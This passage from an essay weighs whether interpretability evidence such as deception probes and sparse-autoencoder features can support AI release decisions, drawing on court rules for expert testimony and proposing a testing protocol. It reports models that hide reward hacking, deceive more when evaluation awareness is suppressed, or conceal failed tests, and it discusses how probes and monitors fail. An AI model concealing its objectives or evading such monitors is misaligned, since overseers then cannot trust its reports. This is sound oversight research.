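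*AxBench* also scores steering from 0 to 2. Autoencoder features scored 0.165, compared with 0.894 for writing the concept into the prompt and 0.615 for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the autoencoder score. They chose and labelled features using tagged posts from online forums, set the steering strength separately for each feature, and got close to the LoRA score, though still below prompting. Their method was sensitive to two settings that they tuned by hand. To guard against inflated results, they kept one layer and four forums out of the tuning.

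The two teams even describe the original procedure differently. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the earlier researchers used one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues write that they chose a strength for each concept. If specialists can disagree about the procedure used in a published benchmark, a reviewer is unlikely to be able to reconstruct an unpublished test from a paragraph in a safety case.

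Neither benchmark sets a pass mark for use in a safety case or requires developers to disclose failed attempts. Both depend on concepts with known labels, such as professions or first letters, and neither tests whether a model is lying. A high score would show that the tool is generally good, but not that the developer used it properly on the model in the safety case.

### A minimal protocol

A reviewer could fill much of this gap by imposing conditions on the test itself. For the deception probe, they might be these:

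1. Before running the probe on the pre-release transcripts, the developer gives the reviewer a dated document. It states the claim, the result that would count against it, and every setting listed above.
2. The developer trains on one set of labelled cases and chooses settings on a second. Someone outside the team holds a third set and uses it once, to measure sensitivity and specificity. No scenario appears in more than one set.
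3. The developer sets the threshold on separate honest transcripts like those in the safety case, states whether the false positive rate counts tokens, replies or transcripts, and does not move the threshold afterwards.
4. The developer discloses every run, including abandoned ones, from an automatic log. If several settings reach the final test, it reports them all and corrects for their number.
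5. The document lists the faults, such as a corrupted recording, that would justify a repeat. The developer then repeats every test the fault could have affected and reports both sets of results.
6. If the claim concerns a feature, the developer retrains the autoencoder with several seeds, at least two dictionary sizes and at least two sparsity settings. It reports whether the feature reappears and how many labelled cases it misses.
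7. Someone outside the team repeats the test from the document alone, then compares the result with the developer's code.

If fatigue had been a listed fault, the fifth condition would probably have required Laken to repeat the billing scan as well, because Semrau also mentioned some fatigue after that one. The seventh condition would probably have exposed the mistake in Apollo's threshold code, because the written method and the code produced different results.

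The sixth condition is a compromise, because training autoencoders for large models takes a lot of compute. If a feature reappears in all five extra runs, its true reappearance rate could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is at least 95%, the feature would have to reappear in all of 59 runs.

### The risk of freezing a young field

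Researchers may object that it is too early for standards. Methods change quickly, and Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders within a year of releasing Gemma Scope. A regulator that required a minimum reconstruction score in 2024 might have ruled out Matryoshka autoencoders, which turned out to be better at separating concepts. The objection is sound against any rule that prescribes a layer, a dictionary size or a benchmark score.

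The protocol above prescribes none of these. A developer may use any method, even a new one, if it records the settings and keeps to them for one test. It may explore freely before the test. If it finds something unexpected in the transcripts, it can write down the new claim and test it on new transcripts. Crime laboratories accredited under the international standard ISO 17025 already keep written protocols and records of their errors, and their protocols still change sometimes.

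Setting aside separate test data is difficult because known lies are scarce. If a developer has 96 independent examples and divides them equally among training, choosing settings and the final test, only 32 are left for the test. That is the minimum needed to support a sensitivity of 91%, and only if the probe catches all 32. A small team might reasonably decide not to make the claim yet.

Pham accepted that fMRI lie detection lacked standards because it was new, but he still counted their absence against the evidence. Researchers can work without a fixed procedure for as long as they find that useful. But when a developer cites a probe as a reason to release a model, it is asking other people to rely on one particular test, and they need to know how that test was done.

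## Peer review and publication

A full record of a probe's settings is useful only if someone outside the team examines it, and the Daubert factor on peer review and publication addresses that scrutiny. The Supreme Court treated publication as relevant because scrutiny helps to expose flaws, but not as decisive, since some sound work is too new or too specialised for journals. An interpretability finding about one company's unreleased model could easily be both too new and too specialised.

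fMRI lie detection met this factor in *Semrau*, and the court still excluded it. The journals had reviewed the laboratory studies behind the method, while Laken's scans of Semrau, done for the trial, had been through no such review. Interpretability has the same split. A conference may accept a paper on how to build deception probes, but that acceptance does not cover what one developer's probe found in 500 transcripts.

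### Research done before the dispute

When the Bendectin case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges added their own factor, whether the experts had done their research independently of the litigation. Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. (on Remand)*, reasoned that such research is done before anyone has offered to pay for a particular conclusion, and that an expert with earlier findings on record has less room to tailor testimony. He added that independent research usually has to satisfy funders and institutions, and that few scientists work on any given question, so a party can't easily shop for one who agrees with it.

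The families' experts did their research for the lawsuit, and peer review could have made up for that. But after more than a decade of litigation, no scientist except the defence's experts had thought their work worth checking.

A developer's release decision resembles litigation in that the company wants a particular answer. Suppose it published its recipe for deception probes a year before it trained the new model. It could not have designed the recipe to clear that model, so the recipe deserves some of the credit that Kozinski gave to earlier research. The layer, threshold and transcripts deserve less, because the developer chose them with the release in mind. The point about shopping for experts hardly helps, because the developer employs the people who run the probe.

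Kozinski also asked, in a footnote, what a court should infer when only a party's own experts have tested a method. He left the question open.

### Where the findings appear

Researchers publish interpretability findings in several kinds of venue, most of which involve no formal review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that safety research often appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. It also describes the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central to parts of the field.

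| Channel | Checks before publication | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | Several reviewers read the paper and question its authors. | Whether the code runs and does what the paper describes |
| arXiv, the main preprint server | Moderators screen for topic and basic form. | The method and the results |
| Laboratory sites such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits | Colleagues, and any outsiders the laboratory invites | Whatever outsiders would need the laboratory's models to test |
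| The Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Little, since most criticism comes in comments afterwards | Posts that attract no expert reader |
| System cards | The developer's own staff | Most internal readings, because few outsiders can repeat them |

Nobody appears to have counted what share of interpretability findings go through peer review, and the closest figures cover related groups of papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers that the three conferences in the table accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It found 2,328 on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability. Only 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, and five about model organisms. Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper on deception probes may have been counted under interpretability. According to the post, a large part of safety research never reaches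 these conferences.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that people cite in comments on proposed AI rules. Preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest may have been too recent to have been published there yet. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), 36% of AI safety benchmarks exist only as preprints. A regulator who ignored all unreviewed work would therefore miss a good deal of the evidence.

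Conference review is also slow compared with model releases. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled reviewing from 29 May to 25 June, with late reviews and summaries continuing until 22 July. Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview about two months apart, so a paper on the first model could still have been under review when the second card came out.

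### What reviewers miss

The conferences are under strain. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 5,355 of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 meeting, or 27%. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says this growth makes the process noisier. ICLR has also had to deal with reviews written by AI, as Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports.

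Even a diligent reviewer mostly reads the paper rather than rerunning its experiments. The NeurIPS checklist, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces, doesn't require authors to release code. They need only provide some reasonable way to reproduce the results, and detailed instructions can be enough.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured what running the code adds to a review. They collected 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and twenty by AI agents. Human experts and an automated checker assessed each project against the same list of questions, and both could run the code. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. In one project, the reported correlation was 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the original figure came from only some of the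 examples.

The experts found 87 problems. The automated checker found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed, although the experts had the code and spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. When Bai and colleagues prevented the checker from seeing the code or from running it, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, and many of the failures were problems such as missing software packages, so the 90% is not a failure rate for published papers. It still suggests that a reviewer with only the text misses much of what can go wrong.

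Rerunning published experiments is getting easier, at least where the model is open. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research that attempted to reproduce 16 recent papers. Three human experts rated its reproductions as more reliable than those of two other AI systems, though that rating measures how well it ran the experiments, not how many of the papers' findings were confirmed.

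### Two corrections by outsiders

In October 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced the crosscoder in a post on Transformer Circuits. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lists the post as a "research update". A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each dictionary entry has one strength, f, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If an entry's direction for the base model has shrunk to zero, the entry looks like a concept that only the chat model has. Finding such entries would be useful in a safety case, because a reviewer would like to know whether further training had given a model new concepts related to deception.

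Six months later an outside team tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found 3,176 entries that seemed unique to the chat model, but most of them were not. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which for each entry is

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where d_base and d_chat are its two directions. If a concept matters only a little to the base model, training can save on the penalty by shrinking d_base to nothing, even though the concept is still there. Training can also leave the base model's version of the concept to a different set of entries at no extra cost. Either way, an old concept looks new.

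To detect this, the researchers found the multiple of an entry's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

They also added supposedly chat-only entries to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to the chat model's own. In the original design, the entries that looked most specific to the chat model did no better than those that looked least specific. A revised design, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text, largely fixed this. With it, adding the top half of the entries by specificity closed 50% of the gap in predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half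 closed 6%.

Minder and colleagues kept the method but corrected it. With the corrected version, they found entries that respond when a user states something false or asks for harmful instructions. They saw similar faults in crosscoders that another team had trained, and in Llama models. Their main tests covered only the middle layers of small models and don't establish how many entries in Anthropic's original comparison were spurious.

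The correction to the threshold of Apollo's deception probe is the other clear case. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute could find the coding mistake because Apollo had released its code and used an open model. A conference reviewer who read only the paper could not have found it, because the paper described the method correctly.

Public criticism is quicker than conference review or replication, but it is uneven. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, says that only the most popular online work tends to get deep expert review. The journal would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. That account would help a regulator far more than acceptance alone. But the journal will concentrate on theory at first. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess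 Riedel, say in the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon* that they do not yet plan to support replications of experiments, which are what a reviewer of probe evidence most needs.

### When only the developer has the weights

The hardest case is a developer's unpublished analysis of its own closed model. Outsiders can try the same method on Llama or Gemma, which would expose a flaw in the method, as it did with the crosscoder, but not one that arises only in the developer's model. For example, only people with access to Claude's weights could repeat the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude's evaluation awareness.

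Courts may soon also face the problem of limited access to AI systems. Dellefave (2026), a litigator summarising the new federal reference manual's chapter on AI, reports that credible peer review of an AI system requires access to its algorithm, weights and training data. Developers will object that these are trade secrets. Judges can use sealed records and protective orders to limit who sees the material and what they may do with it. A release committee or an outside evaluator would usually have to get similar terms by agreement.

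However, some checks do not require full access. For the deception probe, each row of this table adds to the access in the row above.

| Access given to an outside checker | What the checker could test |
|---|---|
| Code, probe weights, labels and the score for every token | The threshold, the pooling of scores and the reported error rates |
| Stored activations for the same text | New probes, and controls with random labels |
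| A way to send prompts and record activations | Other kinds of lie, and honest answers that resemble lies |
| A way to alter activations | Whether removing or adding the direction changes behaviour more than a random direction does |
| The weights and training data, on the developer's own computers | Model organisms, networks with randomised layers, retrained autoencoders, and overlap between training and test data |

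The first row would have been enough to catch Apollo's error. The second is also practical, because one layer's activations would fit on a laptop. They take up 80 gigabytes if the 500 transcripts average 10,000 tokens and each activation has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each. The checker would still need to know that the files are genuine, and could test this by choosing 30 transcripts at random and watching the developer rerun them. If the developer had altered a tenth of the transcripts, the sample would include at least one altered transcript about 96% of the time.

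Developers can reasonably defend studying their own models on the ground that nobody else can study the strongest ones. If reviewers ignored this work, they would know less about the systems that worry them most. In-house research can also produce findings that go against the company's interest. Anthropic reported that suppressing evaluation awareness raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and this finding is more believable because it was unwelcome to the company.

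This reply explains why the first study of a closed model comes from its developer, but not why there should be no second study by outsiders. Much of the research supporting fMRI lie detection came from Cephos, the company selling the test. Other neuroscientists could still check its claims without its permission because they had scanners and could recruit their own volunteers, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may check its work.

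The reviewer, not the developer, should choose who does that second study, for the reason Kozinski gave about shopping for experts. The checkers should also be free to publish an unfavourable result, after a delay if the developer has to fix a security problem first. Time is a more serious obstacle, since the correction to the crosscoder took six months but a release decision may take only weeks. A developer could shorten the check by giving the checkers access to the model while it is still being trained, so they can prepare their tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeat them on the final version.

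## General acceptance: whose agreement counts

General acceptance is the last of the Daubert factors and was the whole of the earlier *Frye* test. It concerns what a scientific community thinks of a method, whereas an outside check can show whether one developer's result holds up. Whether a method counts as generally accepted often depends on which community the reviewer asks.

People who practise a technique usually accept it, since few would build a career on a method they thought worthless. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) gives the example of handwriting identification. Three professors of law and psychology, none of them handwriting examiners, attacked the method in 1989, and the examiners kept using it. Twenty years later, a National Research Council report questioned the practices of forensic examiners more generally. Whether a judge in the 1990s found general acceptance or serious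 doubt could have depended on whether the judge asked the examiners or their critics.

In *Semrau*, Magistrate Judge Pham found that scientists did not accept fMRI for detecting lies in real cases, although nobody disputed that they accepted fMRI itself. Scientists had published about 8,700 articles on fMRI and its applications since 1991, and the prosecution did not challenge its general reliability. Surgeons use it to map the brain before removing tumours, as Moriarty notes. In his report for the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, Pham quoted a magazine article saying that the lie-detection researchers "haven't convinced the broader neuroscience community". Cephos, the company offering the lie-detection service, called it "scientifically validated" on its website, but researchers allied with the company had written in 2008 that the method was not ready for real use.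 In their affidavits supporting Semrau's evidence, they still said only that the findings had held up in a "controlled laboratory setting".

The specialists and the wider field therefore gave Pham much the same answer. A reviewer of interpretability evidence may hear several different ones.

### What each community can judge

At least four groups could claim to be the relevant community for a deception probe.

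| Community | What it can judge | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| People who build probes and autoencoders | Whether the developer trained and ran the tool properly, and how such tools usually fail | Weaknesses that everyone in the specialty has learned to live with |
| Machine-learning researchers at large | Whether a simpler method would do as well, and whether the test data were too easy | Faults peculiar to these tools, such as feature absorption |
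| Statisticians and measurement scientists | Whether the labelled lies represent the lies that matter, and whether the sample supports the error rate | Whether an intervention pushed the model into a state it never reaches on its own |
| Safety evaluators | Whether the claim answers the question on which the release depends, and how a model might evade the test | Technical errors in the reading itself |

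A safety case needs all four kinds of judgement, so counting votes across the groups would be a mistake. If forty probe builders endorse the developer's method but the labels are wrong, the conclusion is still unsupported. The prosecution in *Semrau* called both a neuroscientist and a statistician, and the statistician gave much of the testimony that undermined Laken's error rates. The groups also overlap. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both build lie detectors and evaluate models.

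### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Practitioners sometimes come to doubt their own tools, and those doubts carry particular weight. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025 the team tested whether this work was proving worthwhile, and published the results as informal notes that it did not think suited to a paper.

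Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying) to some harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that had not appeared in training.

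An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on these unfamiliar ones. A probe using about 20 of the autoencoder's dictionary entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the best single entry could not fit the training data. The researchers had expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few dictionary entries has less opportunity to pick up accidental differences between the training sets.

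They then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

The comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they helped clean the data. One dictionary entry that separated the two training sets well responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. The task also differs from detecting deception, because harmful intent belongs to the user and usually shows in the prompt, while a lie depends on what the model believes.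 However, the team notes that Apollo Research had found linear probes better than autoencoder probes for detecting deceptive behaviour too.

Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. The team based this decision on more than one experiment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found several uses in which autoencoders looked promising, then got similar results with simpler methods. "We were initially tricked by promising results", the researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adding that they had really wanted autoencoders to win. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known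 features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

However, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found autoencoders slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, where the signs may appear anywhere in a long prompt.

Researchers often study a method because they do not yet know whether it works, so a reviewer could easily mistake popularity for acceptance. Anyone who judged sparse autoencoders by how many people were working on them would have thought them well established shortly before one of the leading teams cut back its own work.

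### Opinion at the end of 2026

Nobody appears to have polled researchers on whether internal readings are ready to support a release decision, so a reviewer has to rely on published positions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025, comes closest to a collective statement. Its authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. They think the field still has a long way to go, but they present the paper as a synthesis, not as each author's view.

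Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, describes its move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards safety problems on which it can measure progress in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", but as part of a portfolio of methods. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that there is no "realistic world" in which researchers understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

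Some researchers think this pivot gives up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that nobody can say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. A reviewer does not have to settle this dispute about which research to pursue, because a theory that may transform the field in ten years cannot support a release now.

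Anthropic has continued to use internal readings in its system cards throughout 2026, which shows that one leading developer finds them useful in an audit. This is weak evidence of general acceptance because Anthropic was using its own method, as Cephos did. Anthropic also did not rely on the readings alone for Claude Opus 4.6, but followed them up with an intervention.

The broadest recent statement is the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and researchers from Oxford, Anthropic and EleutherAI. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They say one risk of using these methods for safety is false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding. They also say the field's standards are still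 evolving, and cite recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

Acceptance therefore depends largely on the use. Researchers widely accept probes and features as ways to explore a model and suggest hypotheses. Support is growing for probes as monitors that need little compute, and the Google DeepMind team expects them to have many practical uses in leading models. But none of these sources endorses a probe or feature as proof that a model is safe, and Nanda comes close to ruling it out. A developer that cites the popularity of probes in its safety case is treating acceptance for exploration and monitoring as acceptance for proving safety, as Cephos would have done by citing the 8,700 articles on fMRI.

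### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt with a doctorate in statistics, wants courts to stop judging scientific methods and defer to the experts' consensus. Courts call experts because judges and jurors do not know the subject, and then expect judges and jurors to choose between the experts. Judge Learned Hand pointed out this paradox in 1901. Cheng also cites psychological experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the underlying study was valid. Cheng argues that manuals and short courses cannot solve the problem because expertise takes years to acquire.

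Under the proposed Rule 702A, a court would treat a specialised fact as established if "the relevant scientific community believes" it. The jury would decide whether scientists believe that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does. Each side would still call experts, but they would testify about their field's view rather than their own. Cheng defines a consensus as a position that even reasonable dissenters would agree represents the field, so a consensus need not be unanimous.

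Cheng insists that this is not a return to *Frye*. Judges applying *Frye* traditionally decided whether experts accepted a method, whereas Cheng would have juries decide whether experts have reached a consensus on a fact. If there is no consensus, the jury decides the scientific question as it does now, preferably by choosing between established schools of thought.

Other scholars accept much of Cheng's diagnosis but would give judges a larger role. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, would keep a hearing in which the judge uses consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight they deserve. In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of the Daubert regime. Schachtman Law is more critical, objecting in *Further Thoughts on Cheng's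 Consensus Rule* that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702 all endorsed the gatekeeping that Cheng would abolish.

Schachtman Law's *Consenus is Not Science* raises a more awkward problem by disputing Cheng's evidence of a consensus among statisticians. Cheng writes that they have concluded that the usual 0.05 threshold for significance distorts more than it helps, and cites a 2016 statement from the American Statistical Association. According to Schachtman Law, the statement contains no such conclusion, and a committee appointed by the association's president made this clear in 2021. Whoever is right, two informed readers disagree about what the statement concluded, and Cheng's rule assumes that a jury with no training can settle such disputes.

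### Consensus in a young and concentrated field

A reviewer could use Cheng's approach today to answer one general question, whether researchers believe that a probe can prove a model safe. The published positions suggest they do not, and the reviewer can learn this without understanding activations.

A safety case, however, makes a claim about a particular new model, on which the field has no view. Cheng recognises this difficulty and suggests that the jury can either ask what the community would probably conclude about the case, or defer to the community on the choice of method and then to an expert who applies it. For an unreleased model, the second option means deferring to the developer's own staff on how they ran the probe. Laken's mistake with his third scan was also in how he applied his method.

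Cheng also expects an established consensus to change slowly enough for the law to keep up, but Google DeepMind's view of sparse autoencoders changed within a year.

Agreement is harder to interpret when researchers are concentrated in a few companies. Suppose 30 interpretability researchers, ten at each of three companies, endorse a method, and the correlation between colleagues' opinions is 0.5. By the correction used earlier for lies told in the same scenario, their agreement is worth about as much as that of 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or roughly five, independent experts. Even this figure assumes that the companies are independent, although their researchers often write papers together. Nanda, for example, is an author of *Open Problems*, of the Google DeepMind test and of Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Cheng has proposed using citation networks to detect consensus, but in this field such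 a network could easily count the same people several times.

Financial interest is another difficulty. Cheng considers whether special interests may have captured a field, but advises against letting lay people override its consensus because they cannot reliably tell when this has happened. Cheng would leave correction to experts in neighbouring fields or to a new generation. In forensic science, correction took about twenty years after the 1989 article, whereas a decision on whether to release a model may take weeks. The outside experts would also need access to the model.

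A lack of consensus should also count differently for a reviewer than for a court. Cheng does not want plaintiffs to lose automatically when scientists disagree, since a court has to decide for one side. A reviewer can ask the developer for other evidence or delay the release. If the field does not accept a probe for the developer's proposed use, the developer should have to provide additional evidence about that probe on the model under review. This would put new methods at a disadvantage, as critics said *Frye* did, and a new probe may be the only tool that could catch a model skilled at deception.

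Cheng lists two ways to establish consensus that would suit a reviewer better than counting how many experts agree. Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida proposed that two opposing researchers write a joint statement. Adina Schwartz proposed that a third party choose two experts who do not work together. A reviewer could combine these by having an outside body choose a critic to write a joint statement with the developer's team on what the 500 unflagged transcripts support. A statistician and a safety evaluator could each assess the part they are competent to judge.

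The two sides would probably agree quickly that the probe separates instructed lies from honest answers. They would probably disagree about lies the model tells without being instructed to, so the reviewer should not treat the probe's reliability on those as established. Even if the two sides fully agreed on the chance that a transcript is deceptive, the reviewer would still have to decide whether that chance is low enough, because Cheng asks for deference only on facts, and how much risk to accept is a value judgement.

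## Interpretability as skilled judgment: Kumho Tire

A developer that cannot point to a consensus about its method may instead ask the reviewer to trust its researchers. It could argue that they have read thousands of features and can tell what the features mean, even if they cannot reduce that skill to a formula. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar argument in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre.

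### Carlson's inspection of the tyre

On 6 July 1993 the right rear tyre blew out on a minivan that Patrick Carmichael was driving. One passenger died and others were severely injured. The Carmichaels sued the tyre's maker and distributor, and relied heavily on testimony from Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin. The tyre was made in 1988. Its tread had worn from 11/32 of an inch to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others, and it had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson still concluded that a defect had caused the blowout.

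Carlson reasoned by elimination. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, and in his view the usual cause, apart from a defect, was driving on an underinflated or overloaded tyre. He looked for four signs of such abuse: more wear on the tread's shoulder than at its centre, a groove where the tyre's edge presses against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the rim flange. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. This tyre had all four to a limited degree, but he judged none significant.

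The tyre expert's own testimony undermined him. He claimed he could interpret tiny differences in wear, yet he could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his first conclusions from photographs and did not examine the tyre until the morning of his first deposition. In an earlier signed report, he had ruled out abuse simply because the rim flange marks looked normal, without using the two-sign rule. He also said he would ideally look at many similar tyres to judge a suspicious groove, which he had not done.

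The trial judge excluded the testimony. An appeals court reversed, holding that *Daubert* covered only science and that Carlson was relying on experience. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that distinction, because Rule 702 sets a standard for "knowledge" of every kind and no clear line separates scientific from technical knowledge. Judges must therefore screen all expert testimony, and should consider the *Daubert* factors "where they are reasonable measures of the reliability of expert testimony".

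Some Daubert factors will not be reasonable measures of reliability in a given case. A question may be so particular that no scientist had a reason to publish on it, and general acceptance among astrologers does not make astrology reliable. Other factors apply even to expertise based purely on skill. A judge may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has given wrong answers, or whether other perfume testers would accept the way a colleague prepares for a test. In every case, experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

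Eight justices also upheld the exclusion of Carlson's testimony. Nobody disputed that an expert can learn a great deal by looking at a tyre and feeling it, but the trial judge had to decide whether Carlson could work out what had happened to this one. The record did not show that anyone else used his two-sign rule or drew such fine distinctions. Justice Scalia added that judges may choose among the factors but may not do the job badly, and that ignoring a factor may sometimes be unreasonable. A developer therefore could not avoid questions about the error rate of its feature reading just by calling it a craft.

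The National Academies take *Kumho* to imply that experts who rely on experience must explain how they reach their conclusions. They cite *United States v. Rodriguez*, in which police officers interpreted intercepted phone calls. Courts often let officers explain drug slang, but these officers interpreted terms they had first met in that investigation and mostly did not explain how they had worked out the meanings. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted this testimony. An analyst who names an unfamiliar feature is in much the same position as those officers.

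### Where interpretability depends on judgment

Anyone can count a probe's errors on labelled statements, but other interpretability work depends much more on the judgment of the person doing it.

Naming a feature is one example of skilled judgment. If the twenty passages that most strongly activate a feature all describe people hiding money from a spouse, the feature could stand for concealment, divorce or money. The analyst has to choose further passages that would distinguish these possibilities. The top passages may also differ from the many others that activate the feature weakly.

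An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output. Each node is a feature that was active on the prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. The full graph is too big to read, so the analyst prunes weak connections, merges similar features into groups and names the groups. Pruning can make an explanation look more complete than it is. If one path carries 40% of the influence on the output and sixty others carry 1% each, a rule that drops every path below 2% leaves only the first path and omits 60% of the influence.

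The hardest judgment is deciding what a group of features means for safety. Suppose features labelled "secrets", "what the user expects" and "leaving out details" are active just before a model reports on its work. An analyst might conclude that the model is concealing a failed test, but the same features might also be active when the model writes a tactful summary. Like Carlson, the analyst must decide which of several faint signs count.

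| Judgment | What could soon prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| This feature means "secrets". | It is inactive on new passages about secrets, or active on passages about something else. |
| This pruned graph explains the output. | Altering the groups in the graph does not change the output as predicted. |
| This cluster means the model is concealing something. | Usually nothing, unless someone already knows what the model is hiding. |

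A feature's label can be a poor guide to how the feature behaves on new text. *AxBench* showed that a label can sound right even when a different feature tracks the concept much better.

Agreement between two analysts would be weaker evidence, because both could make the same mistake. It also needs a correction for chance. If each analyst calls 90% of clusters harmless, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them even if they assign the labels at random. Statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which is

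(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An impressive-sounding 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Track record and feedback

There is a good argument for judging such work by the analyst's track record. Many skilled people cannot state the rules they follow, and a written procedure is of little use if people who follow it keep getting wrong answers. *Kumho* invites judges to ask how often an expert's method has failed. An analyst who had correctly diagnosed fifty models would deserve to be heard even if nobody, including the analyst, could fully explain the method.

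But experience creates a track record only if the analyst finds out the right answers. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to reconcile two schools of psychology, one stressing the errors in expert intuition and the other its successes. They concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning these generally takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

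Interpretability researchers get quick feedback on some of their work, since they can label a feature and test the label the same day. But a researcher who has spent years deciding whether clusters indicate concealment, without ever learning which models were concealing something, may have become more confident without becoming more skilled. Being good at naming features would not show that the researcher can recognize concealment, because the two tasks get such different feedback.

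Blind tests can supply the missing answers. In what AI researchers call an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. This serves the same purpose as a proficiency test in a crime laboratory, where an examiner receives samples whose source the organisers already know.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

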